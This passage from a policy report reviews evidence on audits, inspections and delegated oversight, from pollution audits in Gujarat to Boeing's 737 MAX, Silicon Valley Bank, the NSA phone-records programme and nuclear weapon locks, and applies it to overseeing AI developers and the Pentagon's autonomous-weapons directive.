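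Still, the regulator's information was poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In the supplement's simulations, a regulator that can observe little about pollution does best by concentrating on the few plants that look worst, while a better-informed regulator should spread its visits more widely to reach plants that would clean up cheaply if inspected.

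Discretion can also help when regulators set penalties. Kang and Silveira studied the enforcement of water pollution rules in California and estimated that penalties for similar violations differed mostly because compliance would cost some polluters more than others, not because individual regulators had different preferences. In their model, removing this discretion would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm. This is consistent with the Gujarat result, although their study was not an experiment.

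In the Gujarat experiments, plants that chose their auditors could buy favourable reports, but the regulator made better use of its inspections when it chose which plants to inspect. The results therefore support limiting an organisation's discretion over who inspects it, while letting the overseer choose its targets instead of selecting them at random.

More data may do little if the regulator cannot act on it. In another experiment in Gujarat, all the plants were installing continuous emissions monitors, but only some sent the readings to the regulator. 3ie (2020), which funds evaluations of development programmes, published the researchers' two explanations for why sending the data might have made little difference. The monitors alone may have changed behaviour in both groups, or plants may have ignored the reporting because the regulator could not yet punish anyone based on the readings.

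### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

In Gujarat, extra inspections modestly raised the chance of a visit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of making an audit certain in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building began, Olken told a random group of villages that auditors would definitely come.

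Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the villages had used. Olken combined these estimates with local prices and wages to work out what each road should have cost, then measured theft by comparing this with what the village claimed to have spent. About 28% of the money was missing in villages without the guaranteed audit. The guarantee reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

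Olken also tested a form of alarm oversight. In some villages, researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in some of those villages they also handed out anonymous comment forms. More people attended, but on average the amount of missing money hardly changed. Theft of wages fell, but theft of materials did not. Villagers know whether they were paid, but few can tell how much gravel lies under a road, and each villager loses only a little when some goes missing.

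Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which seldom prove theft. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get jobs on the project in the audited villages, so an audit can push misconduct towards whatever the auditor does not check.

### Safety inspections in California

Random inspections can work, despite the weak result in Gujarat. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, used inspections that California's workplace safety regulator had assigned at random in dangerous industries. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

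Injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of the claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. The larger fall in costs suggests that the workplaces became safer, and that employers weren't just hiding injuries, because an amputation is harder to hide than a sprained wrist.

Several differences could explain why random inspections had a larger effect in California than in Gujarat. The California regulator drew its sample only from dangerous industries, so even a random visit was likely to find something worth fixing. Many safety hazards are also cheap to fix once an inspector points them out, while pollution equipment is expensive to buy and run. And the Gujarat experiment added visits to plants that the regulator already inspected about once a year, so it mostly measured the value of additional inspections.

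### Autonomy and the official who monitors

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that changed how much a unit could decide, rather than how closely someone watched it, as in the studies above. The researchers worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 officials who buy everyday supplies, such as paper and printer toner, for public offices in 26 districts. A separate accounting office had to approve the officials' purchases before the government paid for them.

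The researchers randomly divided the officials into four groups. The first kept the existing rules. The second received more autonomy, through cash its officials could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the accounting office could demand. The third could earn bonuses for good value, and the fourth had both the autonomy and the bonuses. The researchers measured the price each official paid, adjusted for quality so that buying lower-quality paper did not count as a saving.

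Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality, while the bonuses had little effect on average. Both results depended on the accounting office that monitored purchases. Some offices approved purchases promptly, while others held many approvals until the end of the financial year. Autonomy saved more money where the office was slow, and the bonuses worked only where it was prompt.

Suppliers who expect to wait months for payment will probably charge more or refuse to sell. An official whose monitor is slow can do little about this, even for a large bonus, but can avoid some of the delay by paying from a cash fund. When the monitor is prompt, the price depends more on how hard the official bargains, so a bonus can lower it. Autonomy then helps little, because the check it removes was doing little harm.

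Aghion and Tirole judge decisions by the overseer's interests, but in Punjab the overseer sometimes did its job badly. Whether to give a unit more autonomy therefore depends partly on how well its overseer does the job. A government can check this by measuring how long approvals take and what they achieve.

Evidence from Nigeria is similar but weaker. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) combined a survey of management in 63 government organisations with engineers' assessments of more than 4,700 public projects, such as wells and schools. They scored each organisation on how much autonomy its officials had and how heavily it relied on monitoring and incentives. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy was associated with an 18% higher rate of project completion, and the same increase in monitoring and incentives with a 14% lower rate.

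This does not show that autonomy caused the projects to succeed, because nobody assigned it at random. Capable organisations may have earned more autonomy, and failing ones may have attracted closer monitoring. The researchers compared organisations working on similar projects, which removes some of the differences, but they could not adjust for everything that makes an organisation good at its work. The Punjab experiment makes a causal reading more plausible, though it involved much simpler tasks.

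### What transfers to AI

The finding about auditors probably transfers best to AI. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor gives that auditor a reason to be lenient, whether the subject is waste water or an AI model. The Gujarat reform also needed a second team that could repeat the measurement. Repeating it is easy when an auditor runs a fixed set of questions on a known version of a model. It is harder when the auditor has to search for dangerous abilities, because the result depends on skill and time, so two honest teams may disagree. Pollution readings also vary, but the Gujarat researchers could average about 13,000 of them, which an overseer with one unreleased model cannot do.

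Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. In the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms were working in the first year. Far fewer organisations are likely to have both the skills and the security clearance to examine a classified targeting system. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor must learn a lot about a client, as in financial auditing. Most AI systems are complicated enough for this to apply.

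A more basic obstacle is that serious harms are rare. Suppose 10% of AI projects have a serious incident each year, and a new inspection regime would cut that to 5%. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 430 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The total of about 860 is more than twice the 378 uses of AI that the Department of Defense counted. If inspection reduced the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the experiment would need about 4,700 projects in each group. The California study could detect an effect with 818 workplaces because injuries are common in dangerous industries. No experiment of this kind is possible for the worst harms from AI, where even one event would be too many.

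Researchers could instead measure conduct, such as whether a team tested its system after an update or documented why a rule did not apply. These outcomes are common enough to study with a few hundred projects. But they are useful measures only if such conduct reduces harm, and people dispute that in AI far more than they dispute how much gravel is in a road.

The case for letting inspectors choose their targets applies mainly to military AI, where an overseer faces hundreds of projects. A regulator with a handful of leading AI companies can inspect them all, though it must still choose what to examine inside each. Gujarat's inspectors had also visited the same plants for years. New AI overseers lack that experience, so they may need some random inspections at first to learn where the problems are, even if those inspections deter little.

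The evidence on autonomy needs the most caution in applying it. When an official in Punjab makes a bad purchase, the government overpays for paper, and the loss is small and easy to see. The Punjab results are a good guide to routine purchases inside an AI programme, but not to who should approve the release of a dangerous model.

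## Four case histories: Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank, the NSA and nuclear weapons

Investigators can sometimes study disasters that happen once in a decade, or programmes closed to outsiders, by reading internal documents and questioning the people involved afterwards. Researchers cannot study such cases by experiment. The investigators' records on aircraft, banks, telephone surveillance and nuclear weapons show in unusual detail what overseers knew and what they did about it.

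### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new aircraft model before airlines can fly it in the United States. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so Congress allows delegated certification, in which employees of the manufacturer make some of the findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has held a broad authorisation of this kind since 2009.

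Boeing writes a plan for each system on a new aircraft that lists the safety rules and explains how it will show that the system meets them. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate to Boeing. Under a delegated plan, a Boeing employee known as an authorised representative checks the drawings, calculations and test results, then signs a finding that the system complies. The FAA relies on these findings when it certifies the aircraft.

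Boeing had roughly 1,500 such employees, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. Boeing also paid the representatives, which put them in a similar position to Gujarat's auditors. Conflicts of interest among the representatives were one of the five main subjects of the House Transportation Committee's (2020) preliminary findings on the 737 MAX.

Boeing also decided how to describe each system to the FAA. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The first version worked only at high speed and moved the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. It could do so repeatedly, based on readings from a single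 sensor.

This change never got a full review. Good Morning America quotes the committee's finding that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and extra pilot training. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger version, but the agency's key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training later told investigators they had not. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. As with exempt weapons, how closely anyone looked at the system depended largely on how the unit described it.

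Delegation had put at least one qualified checker close enough to the problem to see part of the danger. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that this checker, a Boeing representative, raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including about repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them to the FAA. The concerns did not lead to adequate changes in the design. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

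In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's own analysis afterwards, which Good Morning America also describes, projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, or roughly one every three years. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but it reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the model three days later.

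The House Transportation Committee's final report drew on about 600,000 pages of documents, according to Fortune (2020). The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), quoted the report's phrase "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its wording may be partisan, but Boeing's admissions and the FAA's own risk analysis support the main account.

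Before the MAX could return to service, the FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. Congress changed the delegation rules in December 2020. The FAA now approves each representative individually, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and a manager who interferes with a representative's work can face a civil penalty.

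On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing because workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and nobody had recorded it. The board attributed the accident to Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and listed the FAA's weak enforcement and audit planning as a contributing cause. Congress had aimed its 2020 reforms mostly at design, so this manufacturing failure is weak evidence of whether they worked.

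A case the FAA announced in September 2025 is a better test. The agency proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Such pressure had evidently continued after the law took effect. But the representative reached an honest finding and the FAA learned of the pressure, which is a better outcome than with MCAS.

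The FAA probably gained more leverage by limiting production. After the panel failure it capped output at 38 MAX aircraft a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, so the cap did not always restrict it. Once it did, a single delayed aircraft would have held up tens of millions of dollars in revenue, far more than the proposed fine.

The FAA kept delegating work to Boeing. It renewed the company's authorisation for three years from June 2025, so Boeing employees were still making findings for the regulator in 2026. Since September 2025 Boeing has again been able to issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA.

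### Silicon Valley Bank and the supervisors who waited

Bank examiners have much better access to banks than the FAA had to Boeing. They read a bank's internal reports, meet its managers throughout the year and can demand changes without proving that the bank broke a law. This is why some people want governments to supervise AI developers the same way. When examiners find a weakness, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The finding stays open until they accept that the bank has fixed it. If the bank's ratings fall far enough, supervisors can move to enforcement, starting with an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding.

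The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised Silicon Valley Bank through its regional branch in San Francisco, but the bank remained free to choose its customers and investments. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* explains why those choices were dangerous. The bank held many long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its depositors were mostly technology companies backed by the same kind of investor, and 94% of deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became nervous.

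The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct in April 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its announcement listed four causes, one of which was that supervisors who identified weaknesses had not done enough to get the bank to fix them (Federal Reserve, 2023). The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the American Action Forum. Twelve of the 31 required immediate attention, according to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision. Six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back, and all six dated from November 2021.

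| Date | What the supervisors did | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; considered rating the bank's governance "deficient", but postponed the decision | 16 months |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 9 months |
| 17 August 2022 | Rated governance "deficient" | Under 7 months |
| 1 December 2022 | Warned senior Fed staff in a memo that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession | 3 months |
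| 10 March 2023 | Regulators closed the bank; the memorandum of understanding was still a draft | None |

The supervisors postponed the lower rating in 2021 because a different team had rated the bank "satisfactory" a few months earlier, and they felt they lacked the evidence to overturn that rating. The bank had just passed $100 billion in assets, which moved it to the Fed's group for large banks. The Fed had no defined plan for such a move, so it assembled the new team after the transfer. The August 2022 rating should normally have led to an enforcement agreement. But officials in San Francisco, two divisions in Washington and the California state regulator all had a say in the draft, and some wanted to wait for further examination results.

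The Fed was also short of supervisors. Between 2016 and 2022 the assets of US banks grew by 37% while the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3%. The San Francisco team had 15 of its intended 20 members at the end of 2022. Officials in Washington checked the regional supervisors' work every year, and for 2022 they rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "strong". Some of those officials had helped to agree the bank's ratings, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

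On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current head of supervision, said in an October 2026 speech that none of the 54 findings since 2019 had addressed the bank's core risks from interest rates and liquidity (The Ritz Herald, *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). Her claim is hard to reconcile with the list of findings, which includes six on liquidity and one, from November 2022, on interest rate models. The two are partly consistent, because the examiners had reviewed how the bank managed liquidity separately from how much of it the bank had. For example, they criticised the design of its stress tests without telling it to find more stable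 deposits. Thirteen of the 31 open findings concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. The supervisors had made many findings, some of them close to the main problem, but had not ordered the bank to reduce the risk that destroyed it.

The causes of the delay are disputed. In the 2023 review, staff described pressure from about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, for instance, they dropped a planned enforcement agreement on information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

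Bowman commissioned a second review from Starling, a consulting firm. Its preliminary findings, described in NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), are that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022, but that a long-standing fear of acting without certainty, made worse by unclear authority, held them back. Starling concluded that neither the regulatory changes of 2018 nor any directive from Randal Quarles, the head of supervision until October 2021, caused the delays.

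Both reviews should be read with care. According to the Fed's page on the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, internal staff carried out the first one quickly and with a limited scope. In a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Quarles. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the preliminary report also mostly assesses three earlier government reviews. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman presented the findings. Still, the two accounts overlap a good deal. Both describe examiners who had the information and legal power to act but thought it safer to wait.

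Since then the Fed has tried to make someone responsible for acting. Examiners now report unresolved concerns to senior officials every month. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* describes a plan to put each of five regions under one leader. Bowman wants this because she thinks committees gave examiners "plausible deniability". These changes are a sensible response to what went wrong, since too many people were responsible for the 2022 draft agreement and it had no deadline.

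Other changes could make the old problem worse. The Federal Reserve (2025) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, and *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that guidance the following April. The new version tightens the standards for findings and enforcement actions, according to Starling Insights' *US Fed Issues Updated Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). Examiners can instead make an "observation", which banks may handle at their own discretion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026). A sharper focus might have moved examiners' attention from passwords to deposits at Silicon Valley Bank. But the examiners of 2021 held back because they thought they had too little evidence, and a higher standard gives their successors more reason to do the same.

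Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* adds that, according to several people, supervisors sidelined some examiners or took them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. Examiners who expect this will probably wait until they are certain before acting, however supervision is organised. It is too early to tell whether the new system works, because the monthly reports and the new regions have not yet been tested on a large bank in similar trouble.

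### The NSA and the court's rules

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began collecting American telephone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. The programme initially ran on the president's authority alone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. From May 2006 it needed approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and reviewed the programme about every 90 days.

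Most of the records were about people who were not suspected of anything, so the court allowed analysts to search them only with a telephone number that the NSA had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" was linked to a target. The government had proposed this rule. The NSA decided which numbers met the standard, built the search software, trained the analysts and wrote the compliance reports. The court acknowledged that it had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program".

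From the start, the NSA also ran an automatic alert list. Every day its computers compared new telephone records with the numbers on the list and notified analysts of any match. According to an order by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), the list held 17,835 numbers on 15 January of that year, but the NSA had approved only 1,935 of them (11%) under the standard the court required. The NSA limited further analysis to approved numbers, but the daily comparison was itself a search that the court had prohibited.

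Some NSA staff had apparently believed that the rule covered only "archived" data, meaning records the agency had already stored in certain databases. The judge, Reggie Walton, wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided when and where to archive the records, so on that reading it could decide when the rule applied.

The court knew none of this, because the reports it received were wrong. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted a description of the alert list and asked colleagues to check that it was accurate. The NSA then reported to the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that all the foreign ones had met the standard. Nobody corrected the description, and the NSA made similar statements in its reports until December 2008. The agency later explained that its lawyers and technical staff had used the same terms to mean different things, and that nobody had understood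 the whole system.

That explanation, if true, is a problem for models that assume the unit is well informed and chooses what to tell its overseer. Higher penalties will not deter violations that the unit does not know it is committing, so the overseer needs someone to trace how the system actually works.

According to the U.S. government (2009), lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division found the breach at an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009, where the alert list came up. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) received a notice on 15 January and two weeks later demanded the names of the officials who had known and asked how long the searches had gone on. Nobody outside the government could have reported the breach, because the people in the records did not know that the NSA had those records.

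Once the NSA began to look, it found more violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to these records deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version and ran five unapproved numbers. Two others who had the new version ran 280. In February 2009 the agency discovered that a second automated tool had been making unapproved searches since May 2006.

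The government argued that a further technical fix on 20 February made court action unnecessary. Walton wrote that the court could not accept the "mere introduction of technological remedies" as proof that a problem was solved. The order of 2 March 2009 let the NSA keep collecting records but barred it from searching them for intelligence without the court's permission in each case. If someone's life was in imminent danger, the agency could search first, but it had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. To regain normal access, it had to review the whole system, report every violation it found and swear that it had tested any technical remedy successfully.

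Walton also questioned the programme's value. The NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports in nearly three years, and the government cited three preliminary investigations as examples of results. But the government had sworn that the collection was vital to national security. Walton decided it would not be prudent to halt it, and the March order did not punish anyone.

The remedy seems to have worked better than the original rules, mainly because the NSA wanted its access back and could get it only by showing how its systems behaved. By the end of October the court had renewed the programme and let authorised analysts share results with trained colleagues, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The remedy did much less to settle whether the programme should exist. In 2014 a federal privacy board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism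 investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden made it public.

### Nuclear weapons and locks set to zero

A government can also try to make disobedience physically impossible. Only the US president can authorise a nuclear attack, but President Eisenhower gave several commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, because they might not have time to call Washington if Soviet tanks entered Western Europe. In 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft with a lone American sentry on guard, which added to concern about control of the weapons. To tighten control, the Kennedy administration required electronic locks on weapons, as the Nuclear Secrecy Blog explains.

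The lock, called a permissive action link, is a coded switch. According to War on the Rocks, someone must enter the correct code before the warhead will arm. A thief or rogue officer who has the weapon but not the code cannot set it off. The crew still looks after the weapon but needs a code that somebody else keeps in order to use it.

Commanders disliked the idea because a jammed lock, or an enemy attack that destroyed the communications needed to send the code, could leave them unable to fire when the president wanted them to. This risk was real, and the military gave it more weight than civilians did. Blair (2014), reviewing a history of nuclear accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser, writes that the perceived need for weapons to be ready "overrode concerns for their safety".

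Bruce Blair served in a launch crew for Minuteman missiles in the 1970s and later became a researcher at Princeton. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, recalls asking Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, about the locks on those missiles. McNamara had believed they worked. According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros and told the crews. The locks were on the launch equipment rather than inside the warhead, but they had the same purpose as warhead locks.

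In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied with passages from the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches would be at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for turning a switch that released the code already on the panel, but no step for entering a different one. A manual from March 1978 added a step in which the crew inserted an unlock code.

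The command's official history for 1977 explains the difference. It describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the underground launch centres and install new panels, so that a crew could enable its missiles only after receiving a code with the launch order. Blair points out that the Air Force's document for Congress showed the new panel without mentioning the change.

Blair selected these passages, and the claim that the switches stayed at zero during a launch rests partly on former crew members' memories. But the documents fit Blair's account much better than the Air Force's. If the code was already in the launch centre, nobody had to send it to the crew, whatever the digits were. For about 15 years after the first Minuteman missiles went on alert in 1962, the lock was therefore no technical barrier to the crews it was meant to restrain, although other safeguards remained.

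One of those was a rule that two qualified people must watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. Blair writes that crew members often slept on duty, which broke the rule, and that the Air Force ignored this. The command later wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would have to work more often, so the command decided to let one member nap. To make up for the loss of the second watcher, it installed a lock that worked, which the civilians had wanted for years.

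The 1977 change appears to have fixed the specific weakness, because crews no longer held the code, but rule-breaking around nuclear weapons continued. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, about 300 a year, ranging from mechanical faults to deliberate violations of safety rules. The total may partly reflect diligent reporting of small faults.

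The Minuteman lock and the NSA's software shared a weakness, which was that the organisation each was meant to control also ran it. A lock constrains a unit only if someone else holds the key and checks that the lock is in use. If an AI developer restricts its own model with a filter it can switch off, the filter may be a good safety feature, but it does not let the government constrain the developer.

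### Information, independence and the power to stop

The surveillance court and McNamara needed more information, because both had a false picture of the system they were responsible for. In the other two cases, the overseers already knew of the risk. The FAA had projected a crash every three years before the second MAX crash, and bank examiners had written down their concerns about liquidity 16 months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Oversight in these two cases failed after the problem was detected, which is also where Feaver's model of the military places the weak point.

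Independence from the inspected organisation mattered but was not enough. Boeing paid the people who certified its aircraft, and the NSA wrote the reports on its own compliance. The lawyers who uncovered the alert list worked for a different department and did not have to defend the programme's design. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did not depend on the bank for their pay, but they feared being wrong in front of their own superiors, and no rule about conflicts of interest with the bank would have helped with that.

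All four overseers had the legal power to stop or at least restrict what was happening, but they used it late or not at all.

| Case | Problem began | Effective restriction | Delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 2016, stronger MCAS | March 2019, grounding | About 3 years | A second crash |
| Silicon Valley Bank | By November 2021, first liquidity findings | None before the failure | At least 16 months | Not applicable |
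| NSA | May 2006, unapproved searches | March 2009, court order | 2 years 10 months | A briefing for Justice Department lawyers |
| Minuteman | 1962, no effective lock | 1977, new panels | About 15 years | A plan to save on crews |

Part of the reason is that a full stop can itself do harm. Grounding the MAX would disrupt airlines, and public action against a bank can start the run it is meant to prevent. The court avoided a full stop by restricting searches while the collection continued, and the FAA similarly capped production in 2024 without closing the factory. Both restrictions hurt the organisation a little more each month until it could show improvement. This makes such restrictions easier to impose than a total halt and puts the burden of proof on the unit. But a partial restriction would not have been enough for the MAX in late 2018, because every flight carried the risk.

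All four cases are well known because something went wrong, and this selection bias limits what they can show. Banks comparable to Silicon Valley Bank had about ten open findings each, and most of those banks did not fail. Silicon Valley Bank had apparently resolved about 23 of the 54 findings since 2019, and any disasters this prevented are not on record. Delegated certification has a better record than the MAX suggests, since no passenger died in an accident on a major American airline between February 2009 and April 2018. Hesitation by overseers would not help to explain the failures if it was equally common in cases that ended well, but nobody has collected those cases.

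A failure can still disprove a claim that a safeguard is sufficient. Silicon Valley Bank had intrusive supervision and 31 open findings. Its case shows that access and expertise do not guarantee action, but not how often supervision fails. Hindsight also distorts such cases, because investigators already know which warning mattered. In late 2022, the liquidity findings were on the supervisors' list alongside complaints about passwords and vendors.

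Secrecy adds another bias. The public knows about the alert list because the government later declassified the court's orders, and about the zeros because a former launch officer kept asking. Failures that stayed secret are missing from the record, so the delays in the table may be shorter than is typical for classified work.

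## What the rules for military AI require and leave open

The NSA broke a clear rule for almost three years before the surveillance court found out. Most rules for military AI are vaguer. Whether anyone can enforce them depends on who has to act, by when, and whether someone outside the unit would notice a failure to act.

### Which weapons the directive covers

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy ships counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent after four tanks that an operator picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to attack any tank of that model in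 a valley is autonomous, even if both carry the same sensor and software.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, as long as they have no autonomous mode. The directive also exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
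- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a device that jams a drone's radio link.

All three exemptions cover only attacks on objects, so an autonomous weapon meant to target people needs the review. "Supervised" means an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

Cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons fall outside the directive. So does early research, according to Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the policy in 2023. Breaking Defense also quotes him as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The first review comes just before formal development, which for most programmes starts after the preliminary design review. By then the programme office has settled the basic design, so a refusal is more expensive than it would have been a year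 earlier. The directive does close one gap by counting the operational use of a prototype as fielding, however the military bought it.

The rules leave a larger gap for software that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under the current definitions, a weapon stays semi-autonomous if software finds and ranks the targets but an operator makes the selection, even if the operator accepts nearly every suggestion within seconds. The review therefore depends on who formally selects the target, although real authority over the choice may lie with the software and the team that built it.

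The directive does not specifically assign any office to check a unit's finding that its weapon is exempt, and it sets no penalty for a wrong finding. The FAA at least had engineers whose job was to question Boeing's description of MCAS.

A weapon that has passed the review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. This rule is sensible for hardware that changes every few years, but when software changes every few weeks, developers must repeatedly judge whether the latest update is substantial. Many small updates can also add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a review.

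### What the senior officials check

Two of the three officials who must approve a covered weapon take part in both reviews.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
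| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Tests and training have demonstrated it |
| Limits on an attack | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or stops them | Operators can clearly see what the system is doing and switch functions off |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
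| Monitoring | No separate requirement | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The approvals give each of the three officials real authority to stop a weapon, and the second review requires evidence rather than the plans accepted at the first. This arrangement is close to Aghion and Tirole's remedy for units that may propose something disastrous.

The standards are loose. The officials must check that the design "minimizes" failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so an official can refuse a weapon on almost any serious ground, and an inspector would find it hard to prove later that an approval broke the rule. The directive also sets no deadline for a decision, so a weapon that troops need could wait indefinitely.

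Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the department several questions over a period of months about how it was carrying out the revised process, but got no answer. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process had covered. Without the number of approvals and refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the three officials change what the services build.

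### Waivers and what Congress hears

To waive the senior review, one of the four officials who take part in the reviews must ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, on grounds of urgent military need. A service cannot ask directly. At least two senior people must therefore support a waiver, which makes it hard to grant one casually. But the directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver may last.

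The U.S. Congress added a reporting duty in its defence law for fiscal year 2026. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The Secretary must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The main text must be unclassified, but details can go in a classified annex.

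The law also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid the duty by replacing the document. It could still reduce the number of notices by narrowing the review. Because the notice can arrive a month after the waiver, Congress may learn of an urgently needed weapon only after troops have used it.

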